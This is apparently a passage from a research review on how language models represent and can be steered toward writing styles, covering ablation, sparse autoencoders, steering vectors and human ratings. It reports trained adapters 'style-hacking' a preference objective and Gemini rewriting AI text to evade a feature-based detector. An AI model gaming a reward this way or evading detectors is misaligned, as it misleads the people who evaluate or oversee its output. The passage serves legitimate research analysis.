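Yao and colleagues also ran a small steering test in which they gave Qwen 400 contexts from Twitter, asked it for a follow-up question to each, and added the Twitter difference of averages at one of seven layers. GPT-5.1 scored the questions from 1 (purely informational) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). The scores rose fairly steadily with steering strength and reached about 7 at several layers. A direction that recognises rhetorical questions can therefore produce them too, although the researchers warn that recognition doesn't guarantee this. They didn't steer with the Reddit direction. If it produced long arguments while the Twitter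 direction produced outbursts, that would show that the two directions affect the model's writing differently, and not just that a probe can tell them apart.

### Switching off the neurons for a style

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers often looked for concepts in single neurons, which are units in the feed-forward part of a layer, the part that processes each token separately. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) tried to find neurons specific to one style and switch them off. This ablation experiment used true text style transfer, so it is directly relevant to the sceptic's second step.

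To find the neurons for formal and informal writing, researchers in one study ran LLaMA-3-8B on texts in each style and kept the neurons with positive activations. For each style, they selected the most active of these, between 500 and 10,000, then removed any neuron on both lists, because most active neurons respond to both styles. When they used an earlier method designed to find neurons for particular languages, nearly 95% of the neurons it found for Democratic and Republican writing were the same.

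They then set some of these neurons to zero and asked the model to rewrite texts. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style. The figures in brackets are perplexities, which measure how unlikely the text is under GPT-2, so lower is more fluent.

| Rewriting | All neurons on | Source style off | Target style off | Source style off, with new decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
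| Informal to formal | 80.0 (92.5) | 80.5 (104.2) | 76.3 (113.1) | 80.8 (90.8) |
| Formal to informal | 11.2 (87.7) | 13.6 (96.8) | 8.5 (106.2) | 14.4 (81.5) |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5 (105.4) | 80.1 (127.3) | 65.5 (136.1) | 80.6 (104.9) |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8 (92.3) | 19.4 (105.1) | 9.3 (112.5) | 23.3 (83.4) |

Switching off the source style raised accuracy in all four cases, though by less than one point in two of them. Lai and colleagues explain that source-style words lose probability, which leaves more for target-style words. Fluency fell because the model then tended to string target-style words together whether or not they made a good sentence.

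Switching off the target-style neurons lowered accuracy in all four cases, by 14 points for politeness. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the neurons contribute to the style. It also counts against another explanation for the gain. LLaMA-3 often returns its input unchanged, as it did for 34% of the polite texts it was supposed to make impolite, and any disturbance might raise the style score by interrupting this copying. If that were the explanation, switching off the target-style neurons should have raised accuracy too. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to switching off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, because switching off the target-style neurons also damaged fluency the most, and garbled text is less likely to pass as polite.

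To repair the fluency, Lai and colleagues changed how the software picks each word. They adapted a technique called contrastive decoding, which calculates the next-word probabilities both from the final layer and from an earlier one. The earlier layer is whichever of a few late layers disagrees most with the final one. Each word that is likely enough at the final layer then gets the score

log(p_final / p_earlier)

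If the probability of "moist" rises from 0.1 at the earlier layer to 0.3 at the final one, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. A word that stays at 0.3 scores 0. Lai and colleagues argue that function words such as "the" keep a steady probability from layer to layer, that switching off neurons causes sudden jumps in the last few layers, and that comparing layers lets the software adjust for these jumps. But the formula alone gives higher scores to words whose probability jumps late, so it isn't clear why this should restore fluency. Perplexity did, however, fall below that of the unmodified model in all four cases.

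The new decoding is useful only when the source neurons are also turned off. For turning Shakespeare into modern English, accuracy was 63.8% with neither change, 63.2% with only the new decoding, 68.4% with only the source neurons off, and 73.4% with both.

One sample output shows the limits of these scores. The request "It's hot, open the window" became "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is politer but means that the speaker, not the listener, would open the window.

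### A caution from "Bartleby"

In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared how GPT-2's neurons responded to Herman Melville's story "Bartleby, the Scrivener" and to GPT-4's imitation of it. Switching off the 50 neurons that best distinguished the two texts raised the style score of GPT-2's own output from 0.793 to 0.997, although one would expect an ablation to lower it. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons which respond to literary prose may interfere with writing it.

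This experiment is poor evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. It used three prompts, all based on "Bartleby". The abstract gives the largest difference between the two texts as 1.4 standard deviations, while the tables give 3.12. In a separate test, Enkhbayar switched off neurons in one, two, three or four layers, and the style score fell each time. The published sample of unsteered output follows Melville's opening almost phrase for phrase, so GPT-2 had probably memorised some of the story. Switching off neurons that respond to "Bartleby" may have disrupted the model's recall of that one text, which would be weak evidence about literary style.

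### Features for input and features for output

Sparse autoencoders make the gap between recognising and producing easier to study, because an experimenter can measure both for the same feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports both measurements for 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models.

Both scores use a list of 20 words (strictly, tokens) for each feature, found by treating the feature's direction as the final layer's activation and taking the words it would make most likely. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that are also on this list. The output score is how much the probability of the list's leading word rises, with a small adjustment for rank, when the feature is amplified while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

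Two features show the difference between recognising a pattern and producing it. A feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on a story, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers amplified it, the model described a girl in a crowd with messy hair, which fits the feature's word list.

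Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, while in the last third it was the other way round. Many features in the middle layers scored low on both, perhaps because they do intermediate work that isn't directly connected with particular words.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar division in Llama 3.1 8B by examining the model's weights, without running it on any text. Features matched input words in early layers and output words in late layers. They then removed individual features while the model ran. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature matched to a word changed that word's score more than removing a comparable feature did.

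The study also explains why labels can mislead in Gemma. Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read words and to predict them, so an early feature that only recognises "primary" also looks as though it would make the model write "primary". Llama has separate tables, which makes the two roles easier to tell apart. Some features in both families had a third role that no list of words would reveal: they influenced which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

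Choosing features by output score improves steering. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, Arad and colleagues raised the average for SAE features in Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over their own unfiltered results. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores published in AxBench. The filter also discards the concepts whose features fail, so the higher average covers fewer concepts. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored about 1.07.

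The output score may be a bad guide to style. It works well for a feature about hair because hair has its own vocabulary. A feature for long sentences or dry understatement might make hundreds of words only slightly more or less likely, so it would score close to zero even if it worked perfectly. A better score for such features would measure the style of a whole paragraph.

Many researchers still choose features by how well they correlate with the target behaviour, as Scalena and colleagues did with mutual information. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this approach across several steering methods and tasks and consistently found that the most correlated features were not the best set for steering.

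### Do easily described features steer better?

A feature with a clear label, such as "formal wording", seems promising for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether clear labels go with good steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering on AxBench.

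Across the SAEs, interpretability and steering performance had a Kendall's τ of 0.298. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair therefore also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54, and seemed to disappear as more features were active at once.

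They then selected the features that most changed how concentrated the next-word probabilities were. This raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected by Arad and colleagues' output score. The correlation between interpretability and the resulting improvement was −0.069, which is close to zero.

Wang and colleagues take this to mean that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage improvement, not with the final steering score. An SAE that steers well before selection has less room to improve, so interpretable SAEs could still be the better ones afterwards. The first result, that a clear label is weak evidence that a feature will steer well, is easier to rely on. The study compared whole dictionaries on general concepts, so it doesn't show whether a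 clearly labelled style feature is a better choice than a vaguely labelled one from the same dictionary.

### What preference training does with style features

In the experiments so far, a researcher chose which features to change. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used training to select them instead. Companies commonly refine a language model by showing it pairs of answers and training it to favour the one that people, or another model, preferred. Ferrao and colleagues wanted to know which features this training relies on.

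Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL) left Gemma 2 unchanged and trained a small adapter to raise or lower SAE features at one layer, with a fresh decision at each token. Training pushed the model to give the preferred answer a clearly higher probability than the rejected one, after adjusting for length. A language model used the features' descriptions to sort them into groups, including "style" (markdown, lists and punctuation) and "alignment" (matters such as honesty, ethics and safety).

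After training, the researchers cancelled the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time:

| Condition | Loss, Gemma 2 2B | Loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

In the smaller model, cancelling the style changes undid 58% of the improvement, and cancelling the alignment changes undid about 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. The adapter had evidently learned to favour well-presented answers, a behaviour Ferrao and colleagues call "style-hacking".

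This answers the sceptic's second step better than a probe can. The features were labelled from the texts that activate them, and changing them greatly changed the probabilities Gemma gave to whole answers. However, the "style" here is mostly formatting, which is very different from an author's manner. The ablation also cancelled the adapter's edits but left Gemma's own use of the features unchanged, so it shows what the adapter relied on, not what Gemma relies on when it writes normally.

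The adapted models also wrote very badly. The loss depends on how the model rates existing answers, and the models did not do well when they had to write their own. In a test comparing a model's answers with a reference model's, the larger Gemma's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Even here, then, learning to recognise good presentation did not teach the models to produce it.

Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that couldn't change the style features. The win rate recovered slightly, to 5.6% for the larger model, and both models did better on a test of truthfulness. The larger model still reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, so its first adapter had relied on those features even though it could have done nearly as well without them. The smaller model's loss only fell to 3.90.

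### What detectors of AI text reveal

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used SAE features of Gemma 2 2B to tell human from machine writing. They kept only features whose written descriptions accurately predicted when the feature would be active, and trained a linear classifier on them. On new texts from a varied collection, one version scored an F1 of 92.2, compared with 75.2 for a Gemma model fine-tuned as a detector and 72.0 for a classifier based on linguistic features such as punctuation and parts of speech.

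Many of the features are recognisably about style. In a collection of academic peer reviews, one feature responded to "seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion. It was active in 59,993 human-written reviews but only 1,133 by GPT-4o or Llama. Another responded to double colons after bold headings, and was active in 11 human-written reviews and 54,293 by GPT-4o. On the more varied collection, the leading features from an unmodified Gemma were mostly about subject matter, such as web code and software licences, so the high accuracy there depends less on style.

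Dugan and colleagues tested whether the feature descriptions were right by having another model, Gemini, rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. For peer reviews, the change in the detector's score correlated well with the predicted change (0.69 to 0.81). The correlations were weaker in the varied collection (0.36 to 0.62). They also asked Gemini to make AI-written texts pass as human. A general request changed the detector's verdict on at most 8.7% of texts. When Gemini received a list of the detector's active features and revised each text three times, the verdict changed on 60% to 100% of texts.

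This is good causal evidence about how the detector works, but not about how any model writes, because Gemma was reading texts by GPT-4o, Llama and others, and its features don't show what those models computed as they wrote. The peer-review features described above come from a version of Gemma that can't write, since the researchers had replaced the part that predicts words with one that classifies texts. The features from the unmodified Gemma could be tested by finding one for hedges such as "seems", switching it off while Gemma writes a review, and checking whether the hedges disappear.

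## Does a style direction hold across prompts, languages and models?

If formality is a real factor in a model's calculations, a formality vector derived from work emails should also make a story about a dog more formal, and perhaps a story in Japanese too. The three views predict different results. If a style is a single direction, the vector should have about the same effect everywhere, except on prompts like Konen and colleagues' factual ones, where the next word is almost certain. If a style is a set of sparse features, some may be specific to one language or kind of text, and the vector may only partly work elsewhere. If style and content are entangled, the effect should depend on the topic, and the vector may push some texts away from the intended style.

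### One vector, opposite effects

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that the same vector could have the intended effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. This was partly because the models were biased towards particular answers, such as "A" or "Yes". Some vectors also stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt.

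*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looks for the cause in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 multiple-choice tests of attitudes. One asks whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. None of the 36 is a writing style. Each question has one answer that matches the attitude and one that doesn't, and the effect of steering is the change in

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

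where a logit is the score that the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities. If m falls, the vector has pushed the wrong way. This happened on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on how the prompts used to make the vectors were written. For individual attitudes, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

The two measures that predicted success were how closely the individual pair differences agreed and how well separated the two groups were. The invented example below shows why agreement matters. Each difference is the activation for the formal version of a text minus the activation for the informal version.

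| | Differences that agree | Differences that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| First text | (2, 0.5) | (6, 0) |
| Second text | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Third text | (2, −0.5) | (−2, −3) |
| Average, used as the steering vector | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Average cosine similarity with that vector | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The steering vector is the same in both cases. In the first, adding it brings every text to within 0.5 units of its formal version. In the second, adding it moves the third text farther from its formal version, from 3.6 units away to 5. An experimenter who kept only the average could not detect this.

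When differences point in different directions, they also partly cancel, so their average, the steering vector, is shorter than a typical difference. In the Llama 2 experiments, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the attitudes easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If all the differences for an attitude were equally long, these ratios would mean that their average cosine similarity to the steering vector was about 0.5 for the easiest attitudes and less than 0.25 for the hardest. Even the best vectors therefore fit the individual examples only roughly.

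For the hardest attitudes, the two groups also overlapped along the line between their averages, but a classifier trained to tell them apart still separated them with little overlap. So the model represented the distinction, but the difference between the averages captured it poorly.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured how strong these relationships are in six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, again with none about style. Their version of separation divides the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance within the groups. Across the models, the correlation with steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 for separation and from 0.63 to 0.82 for agreement. Over all six models, the correlation for separation was 0.76,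 so separation accounts for about 58% of the variation in success.

The two studies explain the failures differently. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the Llama 2 experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) suggest that steering is unreliable when the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated activations that did contain a true direction, and found that separation closely tracked how well the difference of averages recovered it (a rank correlation of 0.91). On their account, steering may fail even when a direction exists, because the experimenter has missed it.

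When a vector misses the behaviour, the reason is probably not too few examples. For most of the 36 attitudes, vectors made from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors made from 500. But a vector can converge to a mixture of the behaviour and something else, as the Yelp vectors apparently did with praise and food, and more reviews would not have removed the food component.

These failure rates shouldn't be applied to style. In the multiple-choice tests, the two texts in a pair differ only in the answer, and the matching answer is "A" for some questions and "B" for others. Each difference therefore contains a switch between letters as well as the attitude, and the direction of the switch varies between questions, which alone would lower the agreement. Pairs of formal and informal sentences don't have this problem, though they have others, such as differences in length.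 Researchers who make style vectors from pairs could easily calculate the agreement from activations they already have.

### Predicting success from the model's own vocabulary

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test that requires no steering. It uses the logit lens, which feeds the activation at an early or middle layer straight into the model's final step, where activations are converted into word probabilities. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct next word gets the highest probability.

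Billa wrote sets of prompts with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", and steered the model from one answer to the other. Across 24 sets and five models, a set's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. Part of this correlation comes from sets that scored close to zero and hardly responded to steering. Among sets scoring above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the models but stayed at 0.84 or more in the other three.

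None of the sets is a style. The closest is positive versus negative sentiment, where steering raised the probability of the target word in Gemma 2 2B by at most 0.019, compared with 0.198 for continents. However, the model had to name a sentiment in this test, whereas the Yelp vectors made a model write with one. The score also requires a single correct next word, which formal writing doesn't have. For properties such as sentiment, which affect the probabilities of many words at once, Billa suggests measuring how much two probability distributions differ instead, but leaves testing this to future work.

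Scores from Gemma 2 2B predicted how well the same concepts would steer in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Tan and colleagues likewise found that behaviours that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in another. If this is also true of styles, researchers could use a small model to find out which styles are worth trying in a larger one.

### Straight lines and curves

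A vector might also fail because the path from one style to another is curved. Suppose the activations for informal, neutral and formal texts are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which all lie on the curve y = x². The difference between formal and informal is (2, 4). Adding half of it to the informal activation gives (1, 2), which is off the curve, and later layers may not process it properly. The step from informal to neutral is (1, 1) and the step from neutral to formal is (1, 3), so no single vector matches both steps.

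In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to follow such curves. Their method describes each activation by its numbers and their products and powers, and keeps the main directions of variation in this description. It then moves in a straight line within those directions and converts the result back into an activation, so the activation usually follows a curved path. Finally, it restores the part of the original activation that the description left out.

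The curved method did better than the ordinary difference of averages in seven of eight comparisons, which used multiple-choice tests of four attitudes on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. In Llama, for example, the curved method raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, while the difference of averages raised it by 16.

The experiment also covered four tones, which do count as styles here, although a sad answer may both describe sad events and sound sad. A language model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 100 for each tone. The table shows the increase in score over unsteered answers.

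| Tone | Llama, straight | Llama, curved | Phi, straight | Phi, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

The curved method did better than the straight vector in three of these comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. In Llama, its average gain was 28 points, compared with 49 for the straight vector. In Phi, its average gain was slightly higher, at 91 points compared with 80.

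Raval and colleagues' direct evidence of curvature comes only from activations for the attitudes. For three of the attitudes, their curved method also took longer steps when a text needed a larger change, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For the tones, the correlations were only 0 to 0.14. So there is little reason yet to replace straight vectors when changing tone. The main argument for a curved path is that it might do less damage to fluency or content, but these scores measure only the tone.

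### Slang in nine languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) ran the widest test of a single style in *A Universal Vibe?*. They used three languages to look for SAE features of informal register in Gemma 2 9B, then steered the model in nine languages.

They began with words that have both an ordinary meaning and a slang one. "Fire" is literal in "there was a big fire in London 300 years ago" and slang in "That movie was straight fire." Using the same word in both literal and slang examples prevents a feature from scoring well just because it responds to a slang word. The collection had about 8,600 human-written examples, covering 130 such words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian. GPT-4o-mini labelled many of the examples as slang or literal, and spot checks found the labels usually correct.

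Kialy and colleagues ran the sentences through the model, recorded the activations at the chosen word, and used a published SAE with 131,072 features. They scored each feature i by

Δᵢ = P(feature i is active | slang) − P(feature i is active | literal)

One feature at layer 20 was active on 60% of slang uses and 8% of literal uses in English, a difference of 0.52. For the same feature, the difference was 0.21 in Hebrew and 0.28 in Russian.

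They then took the 100 highest-scoring features for each language. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists shared 0.74 features on average and never more than seven. The overlap is therefore larger than chance would produce, but most of the top 100 features for each language are not in the top 100 for the others.

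To steer the model, they averaged the directions of the ten shared features, scaled the result to length 1 and added it at layer 20 for every new token. The model completed 20 openings such as "In my opinion, the movie was" at six steering strengths in each language, and GPT-4o-mini scored the completions from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). In the table below, a negative correlation means that stronger steering made the text less formal. The last column compares GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of one fluent speaker per language, on 30 completions.

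| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation of strength and formality | Correlation of judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 | 0.768 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 | 0.474 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 | 0.368 |
| German | No | −0.458 | 0.803 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 | Not tested |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 | Not tested |
| Thai | No | −0.499 | Not tested |
| Georgian | No | −0.328 | Not tested |
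| Amharic | No | −0.437 | Not tested |

The vector worked about as well in the six new languages as in the original three. Across the six, average formality was 0.548 with the strongest formal steering and 0.245 with the strongest informal steering. In English and German, vectors made from randomly chosen features had almost no effect on formality, so the result isn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

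The evidence of transfer is most trustworthy for German, because the judge's scores agreed well with a person's. German is also the easiest case, since it is closely related to English and borrows slang from it. Success in Thai or Amharic would be more impressive, but the formality scores for those languages depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini's ratings. For Japanese, researchers could measure formality without the judge by counting polite verb endings.

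About 10% of the completions switched from the intended language, mostly to English. This could inflate the correlations, because English slang after a Georgian opening would receive a low formality score even though the model had produced no informal Georgian. Switching can't explain the whole effect, since more than 95% of the Japanese completions stayed in Japanese and the effect there was as strong as in English. However, the shared features do seem to favour English, as the words they promote most include "dudes", "vibes" and "swag". Kialy and colleagues accept that English may serve as a hub for the other languages, in which case the features are shared but not neutral between languages.

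They also argue that the model uses each language's own slang rather than translating from English. One of their examples is the Russian completion "бомба", literally "bomb", which they translate as "a blast". But this was the most common slang word in the Russian data used to find the features, so it is weak evidence that the vector also encourages slang that wasn't in that data.

The vector may partly represent enthusiasm. Many of the slang uses are praise, as with "fire" and "sick", while the literal uses describe fires and illnesses. Most of the openings also invite an opinion about something, such as a film, a car or coffee. Steering towards informality could work by making the model's output more enthusiastic. Some of the Russian slang is negative, which counts against this, but the researchers acknowledge that the two uses of a word can differ in meaning, topic and feeling. They describe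 the features as strongly associated with informal register rather than free of content. An informal opening with no opinion in it, such as "gonna grab lunch and then", would be a useful test.

In the new languages, steering towards informality produced most of the change. This is unsurprising, because the features came from contrasting slang with ordinary usage, and nothing in the data was especially formal. Steering towards formality can still remove slang. After the opening "Yo, that party was", it gave "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people", while steering towards informality gave "LIT last night!"

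In a stricter test, Kialy and colleagues steered each of the three original languages with features that ranked highly in the other two but not in that one. The correlations at layer 20 were between −0.72 and −0.77, stronger than those for the ten shared features, though the two tests may have used different ranges of steering strength. So informality in English doesn't depend on the features that respond most to English slang. The ten shared features may be a convenient sample of a much larger group.

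These results leave open whether the style is represented by a single direction or a set of features. The ten features point in fairly different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.15. That is small, though nearly eight times the typical similarity between a shared feature and a random one. But the researchers steered with the average of the ten features, which is a single direction. They could distinguish these possibilities by steering with each feature alone and checking whether one adds slang words while another loosens the grammar.

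Steering also worked at layer 9, where the correlations in the three original languages were slightly stronger, at −0.62 to −0.64. Both layers are in the first half of the model. Billa found that factual concepts could be steered only where the logit lens could read them, usually in roughly the last third of the layers. Register may therefore be steerable at much earlier layers than facts are, and Billa's test could wrongly rule out steering it there.

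### Figures of speech, sentiment and other models

Two further studies found transfer between languages. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) took vectors for figures of speech from one language and applied them in another. This raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, and the average rose for 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. The gains varied with the figure of speech, the language the vector came from and the language it was applied in. The vectors still failed about four times out of five, so this is better evidence of a shared representation than of a useful tool.

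*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) shifted the sentiment of Gemma 3's output in 11 languages. In languages with less training data, a vector made from word lists in many languages worked better than one made from English alone. It is doubtful that sentiment counts as a style, but the result suggests that a direction found in English may fit other languages slightly less well.

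Moving a vector between models is harder because the same position in an activation can represent different things in two models, and the activations may differ in length. The vector therefore has to be mapped into the new model first. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) mapped concept vectors from the features of a Gemma SAE into Llama. The best mapping was essentially a rotation, and the vectors kept much of their effect, though vectors made in Llama itself worked better. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language a model writes in. These worked well for some languages but not others, and vectors for following format instructions transferred less well.

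*From Stories to Features* (2026) compared vectors for the same concepts in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The 20 words that a vector promoted most had an average overlap of only 0.028 between models, compared with 0.001 expected by chance. Overlap is measured with J, as in Yao and colleagues' work on rhetorical questions. The relations between concepts were more similar across models than the promoted words were. These results concern concepts in general, output languages and formats, so they don't show whether a formality vector would hold from one model to another.

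The same method for finding a style direction can give different results in different models. Raval and colleagues' straight vector for sadness raised the score by 85 points in Phi and 15 in Llama. Using one method, Mallavarapu and Gu found mostly stylistic directions in Qwen and mostly structural ones in DeepSeek.

### Which styles have generalised?

The evidence that a style direction holds across prompts is strongest for emotional tone. Vectors made from restaurant reviews or Reddit comments changed Alpaca-7B's answers to unrelated questions, and straight vectors for four tones worked to some degree in two other models. All of these tests were in English. Informality transferred across nine languages, but this has been shown only in Gemma 2 9B and only in short completions. Figures of speech transfer across several languages and models, but weakly.

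The evidence for individual authors' styles covers a much narrower range. Tran and colleagues used Reddit posts to rewrite other Reddit posts, and Popp and colleagues used abstracts to write abstracts. A vector made from someone's emails might fail on their short stories, because it could represent how people write emails as much as how that person writes.

The language experiments also had the model write new text, so they don't show that a rewrite would keep the original facts. Kialy and colleagues' vector would be a good candidate for testing this. It could make German news reports more casual, and German readers could then check the register and the facts.

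## How reliably does steering change style without damaging the text?

Most of the experiments so far used classifiers, embedding models or other language models to evaluate the output. A steered text could score well on all of these measures and still seem flat or garbled to a reader.

### What readers notice

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) showed steered texts to readers in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They used an 8-billion-parameter variant of Llama 3 and made vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 labelled Reddit comments. They added each vector at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. In preliminary runs, higher strengths had often made the output incoherent.

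The 190 participants were native English speakers who had passed a short test of recognising emotions in text. Each read 48 answers to a single prompt, in random order, and rated every answer from 0 to 7 for each of the six emotions and for comprehensibility. The researchers collected more than 7,000 ratings and compared them with the scores of an automatic emotion classifier.

| Target emotion | Readers' average, unsteered | Readers' average at λ = 0.35 | Correlation with the classifier |
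|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.973 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.971 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.157 |

Readers noticed the intended emotion in five of the six cases. The exception was surprise, even though its vector came from 5,839 comments and the vector for fear, which readers did notice, came from only 814.

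The paper's abstract gives effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise. Each is a partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside the variation due to the others. The factor here is the target emotion, not the steering strength. The effect sizes of strength for the same three emotions are 0.291, 0.113 and 0.043. The strength figures for disgust and fear are lower partly because they average over all six target emotions, and there is no reason to expect stronger steering towards joy to make a text more disgusting.

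Strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility, at 0.488. For most emotions, the text stayed comprehensible until λ was between 0.15 and 0.2, then became harder to understand. Diallo and colleagues therefore recommend about 0.15, where the emotion is already noticeable. Comprehensibility fell most steeply for disgust and surprise, and only slightly for joy and sadness. Steering towards surprise damaged the text without making it more surprising, so damage doesn't show that steering has changed the style. The 0.15 recommendation applies only to this set-up. Konen and colleagues, who steered at three layers, used strengths of 0.8 and above.

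Each correlation between the readers' ratings and the classifier's scores is based on only eight pairs of averages, one for each steering strength. A high correlation means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together, even if they disagree on how emotional a text is. At the highest strength, the classifier's scores for disgust, fear and joy were close to their maximum, while the readers' averages never reached 5 out of 7. Steering towards anger also made readers perceive more disgust and sadness, whereas the classifier mostly detected disgust. The abstract presents the mean correlation, 0.776, as agreement about text quality, but the scores being compared were for emotion. The automatic comprehensibility scores came from the same model that had written the texts, though they started to fall at about the same strength as the readers' ratings.

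This is the best evidence that people can perceive the effects of steering, but it covers only emotional tone in one model, not formality or an author's style. The participants also had no source text to compare with the answers, so they could not judge whether steering had changed the content.

### Why more strength helps and then ruins the text

It would be natural to blame the decline on activations that later layers can't process. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show that some of it would happen anyway. They analyse a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly and has no later layers to disrupt. When they steer it with a difference of averages, the probability of the next word w becomes proportional to

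p(w) × exp(λ m(w))

Here p(w) is the word's ordinary probability, and m(w) is its average log-probability in the target contexts minus its average log-probability in the contrasting ones. Words typical of the target style therefore have a high m(w).

Suppose a text begins "The guests were", only three words can follow, and the target is a joyful tone. The value of m is 0 for "seated", 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

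| Strength λ | "seated" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Increasing λ at first makes the model choose "happy" more often, as intended. The probability of "happy" peaks when λ is about 2, then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. A word gains probability only while its m is above the average for the words the model is likely to write, and that average keeps rising with λ. Eventually a few extreme words take nearly all the probability. Because the software repeats the addition at every token, the model is then likely to write these words again and again.

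The best strength depends on the prompt. If "ecstatic" had started at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, "happy" would have peaked at a λ of about 4.3. A strength that suits one sentence may be too much for another, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest adjusting it to the input.

They also prove that, for small λ, steering adds an error in predicting ordinary text that grows with the square of λ. Doubling a small λ doubles the push towards the style but quadruples the added error, which helps to explain why gentle steering seems to do almost no damage. When λ is very large, the output stops depending on the prompt. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before the final step, so when λv is far larger than the original activation, hardly anything of the original survives.

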